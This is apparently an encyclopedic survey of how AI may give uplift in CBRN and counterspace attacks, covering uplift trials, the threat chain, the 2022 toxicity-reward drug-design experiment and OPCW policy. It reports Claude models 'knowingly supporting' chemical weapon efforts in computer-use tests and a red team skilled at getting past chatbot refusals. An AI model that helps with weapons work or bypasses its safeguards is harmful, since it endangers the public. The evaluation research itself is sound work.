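# AI and the misuse risk in nuclear, radiological, chemical, biological and space-related attacks

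## What uplift means and why these weapons are assessed together

Defence planners group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons together because each can cause mass casualties. Artificial intelligence became prominent in this field after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022 and gave anyone with an internet connection a system that answers technical questions in plain language. Governments, AI developers and weapons specialists have since tried to find out whether such systems make it easier to plan or carry out attacks with these weapons or on satellites, and how to prevent that. Much of their work depends on one measure, uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available tools.

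### The four classes and space systems

Chemical weapons harm people through toxicity. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the international treaty that bans them. Its *What is a Chemical Weapon?* defines any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder keeps it for a purpose the treaty permits, in a quantity that fits that purpose. The same industrial chemical can therefore be lawful or a weapon, depending on why it is held and in what quantity. Biological weapons use living organisms, or the toxins that organisms produce, to cause disease or death. Toxins are also chemicals, so the chemical and biological weapons treaties both cover them.

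A radiological weapon exposes people to radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. A nuclear weapon, which only states have built, releases energy by splitting or fusing atomic nuclei, and its blast, heat and radiation can destroy a city.

"Weapon of mass destruction" is an older term with a slightly different meaning from CBRN. NATO's *Weapons of mass destruction (WMD)* explains that the older term refers to the intent to cause large-scale harm, while CBRN refers to the substance, whatever its origin. A leak from a chemical plant, for example, is a CBRN hazard even though no weapon is involved.

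Space systems, which fall outside the CBRN classes, consist of satellites, the radio signals they send and receive, and the ground stations that control them. The means to disrupt, damage or destroy any of these are called "counterspace" capabilities. The harm from losing a signal is mostly indirect, because aircraft, ships and emergency services depend on it. Space systems are linked to the other weapons through rockets. A rocket that launches satellites and a long-range missile that carries a warhead share much of their propulsion, staging and guidance, so help with one can also be help with the other.

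Officials assess the four CBRN classes together partly out of institutional habit, since the same defence offices and emergency planners deal with all of them. A better reason is that an attacker faces a similar series of stages in every class, so assessors can ask of each one which stage AI makes easier, and for whom. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) draws a joint research agenda from five expert workshops, covering AI's uses in detection and crisis response as well as its value to states and other groups that want more sophisticated weapons.

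Grouping these weapons is misleading when a result for one class is applied to the others. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) criticize some AI companies for publishing tests on pandemic viruses without detailing whether the same models could help with a chemical attack. The technical steps are different, so a reassuring result on viruses is not evidence that a model can't help with nerve agents. The same standard can be used for all four classes, but each needs to be tested separately.

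Uplift concerns people who might gain a weapon, or a better one, with AI's help. AI inside nuclear command systems is a separate question, because the worry there is that a state that already has nuclear weapons will misread a warning. The United States is modernising the networks that carry its missile warnings and launch orders, and *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) considers how AI might change the way those networks process and present information.

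### Uplift as a comparison

Suppose a beginner asks a chatbot how to repair a stopped mechanical watch. The reply, which reads as if a watchmaker wrote it, names every part, gives the order of disassembly and warns about the spring that tends to fly out. It provides uplift if the beginner does better with it than they would have with a search engine and some repair videos.

To test whether a chatbot gives beginners uplift in watch repair, a researcher could give forty of them a stopped watch each, let half use the internet and half use the internet plus the chatbot, and count the watches that run at the end of the day. If six run in each group, the researcher has found no uplift, however expert the chatbot's replies sounded. If six run in the internet group and twelve in the chatbot group, the success rate has risen from 30 to 60 per cent. But with only twenty people in each group, a difference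 at least that large would occur by luck about one time in ten.

An answer about a weapon can sound dangerous yet provide little uplift. Much information about biological weapons is already on the open web and in the scientific literature, and Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2025) argue in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models* that a model which accurately repeats it is unlikely to change what anyone can do. However, if the model finds or combines the material far faster than a person with a search engine could, they count the time saved as a form of uplift.

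The result also depends on the baseline. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a planning study from Amazon, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) gave their comparison group a traditional search engine. If that group had also had a capable AI model that anyone can download, the same product would probably have shown less uplift over this stronger baseline. Two studies can therefore produce different results for the same model only because they used different baselines.

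It is also unclear how much uplift should cause alarm. Amazon's safety policy sets its limit at "material uplift", and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes it for never specifying what counts as material. Gupta and colleagues have since described material uplift as an effect that is statistically significant and of meaningful magnitude. That helps, but someone still has to decide what magnitude is meaningful when the harm is a hundred casualties or more.

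Nobody can run the watch experiment with a real weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that such research could breach national security law or weapons treaties, and that publishing it could spread harmful information. Researchers therefore often use harmless proxy tasks, such as growing low-risk bacteria, or ask people to write a plan and have experts grade it. Each substitute leaves out part of the real difficulty. Other tests examine the model alone, without a person using it. The report cites a study in which OpenAI's o3 model beat 94 per cent of domain experts at troubleshooting virology protocols. That score measures what the model can answer, but a beginner may be unable to act on a correct answer.

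### The threat chain and its hardest stages

The threat chain is the sequence of stages an attacker must complete, from choosing a weapon to using it. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a study with funding from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, divides it into five: research and development, acquisition of materials and equipment, production, weaponisation (turning the product into a usable weapon) and delivery to the target. Gupta and colleagues add the choice of target and the attacker's own protection. Ackerman and colleagues point out that parts of the chain, such as target selection and secrecy, have little to do with science. They report that AI models sometimes gave a lot of operational help in their own earlier experiments, which they could not describe for security reasons.

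An attacker has to get through every stage. In the simplest model, the chance of completing the chain is the product of the chances at each stage:

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

With even odds at all five stages, P is 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent. An AI system that made research certain to succeed would double P to 1 in 16. But if acquisition succeeds only one time in a thousand, even perfect help with the other four stages cannot raise P above 1 in 1,000. The formula is only a rough guide, because real stages affect one another (the choice of agent limits the choice of target, for example), but it does explain why specialists want to know which stage is hardest before they worry about a model's answers on the others.

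The hardest stage of building a nuclear weapon is obtaining the material. A bomb needs a kind of uranium or plutonium that takes vast resources and infrastructure to make, and Bajema and Zarka conclude that AI can neither produce this material nor replace hands-on experience with the finished systems. The obstacles to a radiological weapon, which doesn't need such material, are that regulators control access to strongly radioactive substances and that these substances endanger whoever handles them.

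Much of the knowledge and equipment needed for biological weapons is also used in ordinary medicine and biotechnology, so the difficulty lies more in skill, partly because living organisms behave unpredictably. Bajema and Zarka expect AI to help most in early research and much less in weaponisation, where models have few data to learn from. Chemical weapons also require skill and safe handling, and their controlled ingredients are hard to get in quantity. For space systems, the obstacles are access and engineering. Destroying a satellite with a missile requires rockets and tracking that few states have. Interfering with signals or ground stations requires less hardware, but the attacker must be able to reach a particular system and understand how it works.

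Skill of this sort is largely tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down. A watchmaker, for example, knows by feel how far a tiny screw will turn before it breaks. Experts disagree about how much of this knowledge an AI system can supply. Bajema and Zarka hold that AI can suggest troubleshooting steps but cannot teach the practical expertise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that AI systems can already provide some kinds of tacit knowledge, including live advice based on video and audio. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as tacit knowledge, since good advice on a failed step is different from manual skill. Experiments are needed to settle the rest. Bajema and Zarka relied on a survey, interviews and a workshop, finished in September 2025, and they warned that rapid progress could soon change their assessment.

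Aum Shinrikyo's biological and chemical attacks show how much can go wrong even for attackers with advantages that most lack. The Japanese religious movement had great wealth, its own laboratories and members with scientific training. In the early 1990s it tried repeatedly to attack people with biological agents, but caused no known deaths. It had more success with chemical weapons. Its nerve agent attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 injured thousands of people and killed 14, one of whom died only in 2020. Its leaders had intended to kill far more.

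The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who died in 2008 before any trial. A National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle where the material came from. If the FBI was right, an attacker with years of specialist training and access to a government laboratory killed five people. This is weaker evidence than the Aum case that capable attackers can fail, because some of the letters included an instruction to take an antibiotic, and the sender may not have wanted mass casualties. Neither case involved AI, but they show that money and expertise did not guarantee success, and that an attack can kill people even when it falls far short of its worst potential.

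### Three kinds of actor

A novice has little or no training in the relevant science, but the exact definition varies by study. Gupta and colleagues required at least one college-level course for the chemical, biological and radiological parts of their study and excluded anyone with a completed degree in the field. They set no minimum for the nuclear part. Their typical novice is therefore closer to a first-year student than to a random member of the public. The other two kinds of actor are trained individuals or groups, such as a working microbiologist or a movement that has recruited several, and state programmes, which have their own laboratories, staff and secret data.

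Evidence about one kind of actor does not apply to another, because each starts from a different baseline and gets stuck at a different stage. A model might give novices no measurable uplift because they lack the practical skill to follow good advice, while a trained chemist could use the same advice. It might also help novices a great deal with things that every professional already knows. Ackerman and colleagues contrast a small extremist cell, which would ask basic questions and gain most from being able to make any weapon at all, with a state, which would ask about industrial scale or new agents. Bajema and Zarka use "uplift" only for help to the less skilled and call the improvement of already capable actors "raising the ceiling".

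Experts disagree about which of these matters most. Those whom Bajema and Zarka interviewed thought that well-resourced states would gain the most, since they can build custom models on classified data. Many also said that someone who needs AI for basic technical questions probably could not act on the answers. Ackerman and colleagues put more weight on low-skill actors, who are more likely to attempt a biological attack, have more to gain from assistance and can still do substantial harm. Both views could be right, because likelihood and severity are different. Hersman and Nelson object that the present focus on a lone virus terrorist leaves organised groups and states under-examined. Arnold and Mauroni (2026), in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, go further and argue that hypothetical AI-enabled bioweapons draw attention away from what states are already doing, including Russia's use of a chemical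 agent in Ukraine.

Uplift studies also cover only part of the danger, because they measure capability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a standard formula from security analysis, in which risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence, and threat includes both capability and intent. Bajema and Zarka stress that few non-state groups have moved from interest in biological weapons to action, partly because conventional weapons are easier to get and control. But Ackerman and colleagues suggest that capability may affect intent, since access to a helpful model could make an attacker more confident of success and so more willing to try.

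### Tests and safeguards

Dual-use knowledge and tools can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, so developers cannot simply remove the relevant science from their models. A medical student, a poison-control nurse and someone planning a murder may all ask how a toxin acts on nerves, and the correct answer is the same for all three. The overlap is greatest for basic questions, since a low-skill attacker's prompts may be identical to an innocent beginner's.

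Red teaming means having experts test a system by trying to make it do harm. It is good at showing that a dangerous answer is possible. As Gupta and colleagues point out, it cannot by itself establish that access to the model gives a population of non-experts more help than they would have had without it, which requires a comparison group.

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance by a developer, at which stronger safeguards are required. Developers can tie it to a scenario, such as a model helping a non-expert create a biological weapon, or to an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm would be. The scenario is hard to define realistically, and the estimate is hard to make with any confidence. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, describes thresholds as a signal that a model may need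 more scrutiny or protection. The Forum reports that companies have converged on "non-expert uplift" as the threshold to watch in biology. In 2025 several developers added safeguards without proof that their models would help novices, because they could not rule it out.

Those safeguards include safety classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests or answers and flag or block those on restricted subjects. A strict classifier stops more dangerous requests but also flags more harmless ones, like the student's and the nurse's, as harmful. These errors are called false positives. A loose classifier makes fewer of them but lets more dangerous requests through. The developer can adjust that balance only while the model runs on systems the developer controls, because anyone who downloads a model can run it without the classifier.

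## The 2022 drug-discovery experiment and the chemical weapons question

In 2021 the organisers of a Swiss arms control conference invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American drug-discovery company, to explain how someone could misuse AI in its field. According to *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, Switzerland started the conference series, Spiez CONVERGENCE, in 2014 to monitor how advances in chemistry and biology affect the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons. The company's scientists had spent decades using computers to look for medicines, and they later wrote that misuse had never occurred to them. To prepare their talk, they changed a medicine-design program to reward predicted toxicity instead of penalising it.

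The program proposed 40,000 molecules within hours, King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reported when the team published its account in the journal Nature Machine Intelligence. The molecules included a known nerve agent, and the program rated some of the new ones as even more toxic. The team did not make any of them. Its members, who included Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins of the company and Filippa Lentzos, a security researcher at King's, called the experience a "wake-up call" for their field. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, they also briefed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Lentzos hoped the work would be a starting point for policy.

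### What the experiment showed

The experiment showed that software can suggest potentially toxic molecules quickly. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of computational methods for finding cancer drugs, puts the computing time at under six hours. The review argues that the danger lies in how easily the team turned a medical tool towards harm, whether or not any particular molecule is really toxic. This is true of the software, but whether the results bring anyone closer to a weapon depends heavily on how toxic the actual molecules are.

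The figure of 40,000 counts molecules that scored well on the program's own predictions, and the team had set the program to look for high scores. The known nerve agent among the results is some evidence that the predictions follow real toxicity, but it doesn't show that any of the new molecules is toxic. If one in a hundred were as toxic as predicted, the list would contain 400 very dangerous chemicals, but identifying them would require slow laboratory work that could kill the person doing it.

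Even a correct prediction leaves most of the problem unsolved. Some predicted molecules are very hard to make, and others degrade in storage. The experiment covered only part of research and development, the first of the five stages in the threat chain.

The 2022 experiment did not measure uplift. It had no comparison group, and the people who ran it were specialists who knew the software well. The result therefore can't show what a novice could have done with the same program, or how much time the program would have saved a chemist who already knew the literature on toxic compounds.

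Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the prospect of AI inventing chemical warfare agents an "unreasonable spectre", given how many such agents already exist. This seems mostly right for terrorist groups. Aum Shinrikyo had no shortage of known poisons to choose from, and a group that can't make an existing agent has little use for a new one. The objection is weaker for states, because inspectors work partly from lists of named chemicals, and a state with good laboratories might want an agent that isn't on them. The Chemical Weapons Convention would still ban such a weapon, but inspectors might find it harder to recognise.

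### What the researchers proposed

The team suggested that developers could let outsiders use a published model through an online interface and release the code and data only on request, which would give developers some control over who used it and how. The team also wanted a hotline for telling the authorities about a security lapse, or about anyone developing toxic molecules for purposes other than treatment. For the longer term, they suggested that scientific conferences discuss misuse, that funding applications cover a project's wider effects, and that universities teach ethics to science students, especially those in computing. Hendrix reports in *Researchers warn AI for drug discovery could make biochemical weapons* that the team also called for an industry code of conduct, under which companies would train their employees and secure their technology.

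The online interface is the most practical of these ideas because it lets the developer record what users ask for and cut off their access, but it does nothing about models that people have already downloaded. A hotline only works if someone notices the misuse, and a person working alone on their own computer may have no colleagues to report them. The team also considered regulation of commercial chemical synthesis too weak. That concern still holds, since a design has to be made into a substance before it can cause harm.

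### Expert assessments and company tests

By 2025 many more people had access to capable AI, including general chatbots that can discuss chemistry. In the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation's study, Bajema and Zarka nevertheless described the effect on chemical weapons as "incremental gains, not a revolution". The experts they surveyed strongly agreed that AI can help predict toxicity and design molecules if it has enough data, and many noted that such tools already exist and are improving quickly. But the experts thought that turning a design into a weapon still takes expert chemists and suitable facilities.

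Bajema and Zarka point out that, besides facing the familiar obstacles of materials and safe handling, most attackers have little reason to look for better agents because the traditional ones already work. This is close to the point of von Csefalvay's study, which describes AI as "an accelerator, not an equaliser", meaning that it speeds up people who are already capable more than it helps beginners catch up.

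These results are opinions from a small group. Between 17 and 34 people answered each of the main chemical questions, fewer than for either nuclear or biological weapons, and most respondents came from the United States and allied countries. The researchers chose people who advise governments because there are hardly any real cases to study. These advisers know the practical difficulties well, but they may be slow to notice when one has become easier to overcome.

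Bajema and Zarka concluded that AI gives the most help with chemical weapons to people who already have some background in chemistry. Safety tests designed around novices would miss this group.

Hersman and Nelson argue that tests on pandemic viruses are a poor proxy for chemical weapons. They suspect that companies fall short on their safety commitments partly because the companies lack the classified information needed to design good tests. Governments have that information but don't see how suspicious users behave or know the models in the same detail. Hersman and Nelson therefore want partnerships in which people with security clearances from both sides can look at the evidence together.

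They also make the more speculative suggestion that someone who explores a chemical attack with AI may be rehearsing for a later biological one. Aum Shinrikyo went roughly the other way, from biological to chemical weapons. But the case for chemical tests doesn't depend on this idea, because a chemical attack is bad enough in itself.

The developers' system cards partly support the complaint. OpenAI puts biological and chemical weapons in one risk category. Its July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent treated the model as highly capable in that category as a precaution, but the tests it described were mainly about biology. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 also concentrated on biological risks, because the company thought they could have the worst consequences. That is a defensible use of limited testing time, but it leaves outsiders with little evidence about chemistry. Companies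 may run chemical tests that they don't publish. Amazon's planning study is unusual because it tested chemistry separately.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and computer use

In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed test results for two of its models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), both were more susceptible to harmful misuse in some "computer use" settings, where the model operates software itself instead of only answering questions. Anthropic wrote that this included "knowingly supporting — in small ways — efforts toward chemical weapon development" and other serious crimes.

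The word "knowingly" is troubling because it suggests that the models had enough information to recognise the purpose of the task and helped instead of refusing. One possible explanation is that developers have trained models to refuse dangerous questions mostly in conversation, and that this training carries over imperfectly when models work through tasks on a computer.

The finding is much weaker evidence about capability. Help "in small ways" might be clerical work that any office assistant could do, and Anthropic's statement does not compare the models' help with what a person could have managed alone. The help was also given in tests, so it is not evidence that a real user got this sort of help. The risk that Anthropic described as low but not negligible in the same report was mainly that of the models doing harmful things of their own accord, so that description is not an estimate of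 the chemical risk from human users.

Still, the result matters for testing, because companies need to measure separately whether a model complies with harmful requests and how much it is able to help. The compliance tests have to cover every setting in which people use the model. A developer could establish that a model gives novices no measurable chemical uplift and never discover that it complies with requests it should refuse. A model that refuses every obvious request may also be very capable once someone gets past the refusals.

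### The OPCW and the problem of making the weapon

The OPCW's scientific advisers have followed these developments for more than a decade. In 2012 they noted the growth of shared databases on chemicals, and by 2018 their regular review of science included a section on AI. They held a workshop on AI in chemistry in June 2022, three months after the drug-discovery paper appeared. In October 2024 the organisation and Morocco held a conference in Rabat with 190 participants from 46 member states. According to the OPCW (2025), participants discussed risks and also stressed the need for AI's benefits to reach every region.

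A working group of 15 specialists then studied the subject in 2025 and published its findings in March 2026. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contains 16 recommendations, many about how the organisation could use AI itself. It could, for example, use software to review the declarations that governments submit about their chemical industries, with a human checking the results, or train inspectors in simulated factories. The group also proposed a defensive version of the 2022 experiment, in which the OPCW would use AI to look for dangerous chemicals missing from its present lists. This could give inspectors early warning, but the organisation would have to guard the results because attackers could use them too.

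The group was less reassuring than Bajema and Zarka on the central question of whether production is still the obstacle. It agreed that a lack of practical skill and the difficulty of getting ingredients and equipment have historically held back people who wanted to make chemical weapons. But it found that AI planning tools can now do some of the work that used to depend on a chemist's experience, such as choosing a route to a given molecule. It also pointed to AI agents, which can pursue a goal over a long period and try several approaches with little guidance.

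The group's larger concern was automation. In a cloud laboratory, robots at the company's site carry out experiments that customers send in over the internet. The research organisation RAND, which the group cites, counted 15 organisations offering such services. In a "self-driving" laboratory, an AI system also decides which experiment to run next. If planning tools were connected to automated laboratories, someone could in principle design a complex molecule and have it made without doing any laboratory work themselves. Authorities have traditionally looked for weapons programmes by monitoring who buys chemicals and equipment, but this would then reveal only part of the activity.

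The qualification "in principle" is important, because the working group itself says that automated laboratories are still found mainly in advanced research settings. Bajema and Zarka report that automation in chemistry lags behind automation in biology, because reaction conditions are complex and safety rules keep people involved. Their respondents thought it was an overstatement to say that AI could automate most stages of production. A cloud laboratory's customer also needs less manual skill, but has to get a dangerous order past a company that can check who they are, inspect the request and keep a record of it. How much protection this gives depends on whether the company does those things.

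There is less evidence about delivery. Bajema and Zarka's respondents thought AI could help plan an attack and design equipment, but the study concludes that making a chemical usable and stable still takes a lot of hands-on experimentation. No published trial has measured AI's effect on this stage.

So for novices, the older view still looks right. It is less certain for trained chemists, who already have much of the manual skill and could use AI to save time on the rest. The two assessments differ more in emphasis than in substance. Bajema and Zarka asked experts what AI changes over the next five to ten years and heard mostly about the obstacles that remain, while the OPCW's group looked at where laboratory technology is heading. If robotic chemistry becomes cheap and general, the Vienna study's conclusion will need revising, as Bajema and Zarka acknowledge.

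Access to some tools is also still as loose as the 2022 team feared. The OPCW's group found that some companies offer chemical planning tools with little or no check on who uses them, and that anyone can install certain open-source tools on their own computer. It suggested that suppliers verify users' identities, screen out attempts to design banned chemicals and test their models for dangerous abilities before release. It also wants the OPCW to keep an up-to-date list of suppliers and to develop a set of warning signs for national authorities, such as unusual patterns of queries. These signs will need careful handling because one of those proposed, the rapid development of new chemical intermediates, is also routine work for drug companies. The OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI, so it will have to persuade suppliers to cooperate.

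## Controlled trials of AI help in biology

Most of the evidence on AI and chemical weapons is expert opinion, but in biology, researchers have run experiments with comparison groups since 2023. In the first, AI gave no measurable benefit to people planning an attack. Later trials showed large benefits in written plans and computer-based tests, but a much smaller and less certain benefit in the laboratory.

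### RAND's planning exercise

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise that RAND ran with chatbots available in summer 2023. Fifteen small teams of researchers played attackers, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to plan a biological attack. Some teams could use only the internet, while others also had one of two chatbots. Specialists in biology and security graded the plans on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

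The main comparison covered 12 of the teams. Plans from the eight teams with a chatbot scored slightly worse on average (3.30) than plans from the four without one (3.52). If the chatbots made no difference, chance alone would still produce a gap at least this large 64 per cent of the time (p = 0.64).

RAND's exercise could easily have missed a real effect, because it had few teams and their scores varied widely. Among the eight teams with a chatbot, the best scored 5.11 and the worst 1.98. With that much variation and only four teams to compare them with, the published scores are consistent with anything from an average loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. An exercise of this size would detect a true gain of one point only about half the time, and a gain of half a point about one time in six. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a half-point gain, RAND would have needed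 more than 40 teams in each group, all working for seven weeks.

Results from the three teams outside the main comparison suggest that who was on a team mattered more than the chatbot. Two of these teams had little experience of either biology or AI, and their plans came last and third from last among the 15. The third team, whose members were skilled at getting past a chatbot's refusals, scored highest, but Mouton and colleagues attributed its success in biology to careful reading of the scientific literature. Its plan also did not go through the final round of grading, in which the other plans lost more than half a point on average.

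The chatbots' safeguards also limited their help, and one chatbot refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to ordinary searching. The exercise therefore tested what people could get from a chatbot with safeguards, which may be less than the underlying model could have offered.

In Mouton and colleagues' trial, no team, with or without AI, wrote a plan that the graders considered satisfactory. The researchers concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the chatbots of the time, but their results support only the weaker claim that the chatbots did not help much.

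OpenAI ran a larger comparison at about the same time, with 50 PhD-level biologists and 50 students. Biologists with access to a research version of GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher out of ten for accuracy, and students with access scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

### Anthropic's planning trial

By 2025 the models were much stronger. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, while the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved.

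This time the difference was large. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4, people using the model scored 2.53 times as high as the internet-only group and made far fewer of the mistakes that would have ruined the plan.

Better models probably explain much of the difference from RAND's result, but the test also changed. Anthropic removed the safeguards that had frustrated RAND's teams and set a narrower task with a different marking scheme. Nobody ran the 2023 chatbots through the 2025 test, so the exact contribution of better models is unknown.

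The figure of 2.53 compares marks, and a plan with 2.53 times the marks isn't 2.53 times as likely to work, because a single critical mistake can make an otherwise good plan worthless. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier uplift studies for having as few as 8 to 10 participants in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. A trial of that size can reveal a large effect but can't measure it precisely.

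Anthropic itself calls such trials "imperfect proxies". Researchers have to put beginners in a laboratory to find out whether better plans lead to better results.

### Novices in the laboratory

Anthropic ran a very small trial in 2024, in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures. It saw no sign that Claude helped, but the groups with and without Claude both did surprisingly well, so there was little room for improvement. A pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, with about ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory, was also too small to be conclusive.

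Anthropic then helped sponsor a much larger trial by Active Site, a non-profit that tests how AI affects biological work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The team recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates and half came from the biological sciences, so many already knew some biology despite their lack of laboratory experience.

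The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For the second group, they blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries in search engines. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Everyone had a four-hour introduction to AI beforehand.

Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants came to a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence: handling small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. The researchers told them the goal of each task but not how to reach it. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

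The preregistered main outcome was completion of all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed all three. The trial did not detect a difference between the groups.

Only nine people succeeded, however, so different outcomes for a few people could have changed the main result. If two more people with AI had finished and two fewer without it, the success rates would have been 7.8 and 3.9 per cent, and AI would have appeared to double the chance of success. Statistically, the results are consistent with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

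Hong and colleagues chose the trial's size by assuming that about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group would succeed. The tasks proved much harder than they expected, and they later calculated that a trial with so few successes had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial had ten times as many participants as RAND's exercise had teams, but it was still too small to detect such an effect reliably.

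The results for individual tasks are more informative. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3 per cent in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (79.7 against 62.5 per cent), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. This was one of several comparisons, which makes a chance result more likely, but other measures also favoured the AI group. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

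After seeing the results, the team combined the evidence from all the tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, and the upper end of the range makes a tenfold effect from these models very unlikely for this kind of beginner.

The chat records suggest some reasons why the benefit was not larger. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but people trying to assemble DNA often got the wrong sequences and materials. The AI group placed its first orders for materials sooner than the internet group but got them right about as often. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model, although troubleshooting often depends on what something looks like. People who used AI more did no better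 at growing cells than those who used it less. The AI and internet groups both named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

It is hard to say whether a real attacker would do better or worse than the participants, who had a working, stocked laboratory and did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project. Someone acting in secret would find it much harder to set up a laboratory, get the materials and complete the whole project. But the participants could work only during the sessions and could not study at home or ask another person for help, while an attacker might spend years on the problem.

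METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a commentary by one of the trial's authors, who considers the trial informative partly because it established how well beginners do without AI. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, during which four new leading models came out. The commentary proposes a fresh trial about every six months, with quicker tests of each new model in between. This schedule seems sensible for models that a company can still restrict after release but, as METR notes, it doesn't work for releases that nobody can undo.

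### Tests on a computer

Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and several universities, tested beginners on biology problems that need no laboratory. Some of the eight sets of tasks had multiple-choice questions, and others involved programming and design. Ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical training and could program, did the longer tasks either with AI or with only the internet, and had up to 13 hours for the longest.

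AI greatly improved the beginners' accuracy, from roughly 5 per cent to over 17 per cent, which is about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe the beginners with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. Someone who is right 5 per cent of the time has odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives an accuracy of about 18 per cent. Most answers were still wrong, though the questions were hard enough that many experts also got them wrong.

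Beginners with AI beat the experts' average on three of the four question sets for which the team had expert scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems that arise in practical virus research, beginners scored 27.7 per cent with AI and 5.1 per cent without it, while experts scored 22.2 per cent. However, the experts could not use AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. With the same tools and more time, they might well have beaten the beginners, as they did in molecular biology even under these conditions.

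AI gave beginners no advantage on one long virology task. Those with AI scored 0.534 and those without it scored 0.582, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, and they suggest that this removed much of the advantage of AI. If so, some of AI's benefit elsewhere came from finding the right source quickly.

Zhang and colleagues also report that the models often scored higher alone than beginners did using them. In molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2 per cent alone, while beginners using AI scored 25.3 per cent. Many beginners seem to have rejected correct answers or asked poor questions. Uplift could therefore rise as people get used to these systems, even if the models stay the same.

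Nearly nine in ten of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble with the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the safeguards hardly hinder misuse. It is limited evidence, because participants may have had trouble without mentioning it, and many of the questions were ordinary science that a model should answer anyway. The result does show that the safeguards of 2025 rarely kept beginners from getting this level of help.

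The models have improved since then. In September 2026 Anthropic reported in a system card that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on an updated version of the Virology Capabilities Test, on which experts average 0.221. The model also scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had already reported in 2025 that the leading systems were better than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting experiments and could do parts of the design work when given search and coding tools.

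Models' results vary between tests, even among tests of troubleshooting. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, a 2026 model built mainly for programming, scored 43.8 per cent on questions about faulty laboratory procedures, below an expert score of 54 per cent. Models also do worse on problems that lack a clear question and a definite answer, as research problems usually do.

### Trained biologists and newer models

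Since 2025 Anthropic has tested people with more training. In a trial of Claude Opus 4.5, PhD-level biologists using the model scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task as those with only the internet. In 2026 the company reported trials of Claude Mythos Preview involving 33 people. On a scale from 0 to 1, biologists with AI scored 0.64 and the internet-only group scored 0.37. The difference was statistically significant, but even the best plans were not fully workable.

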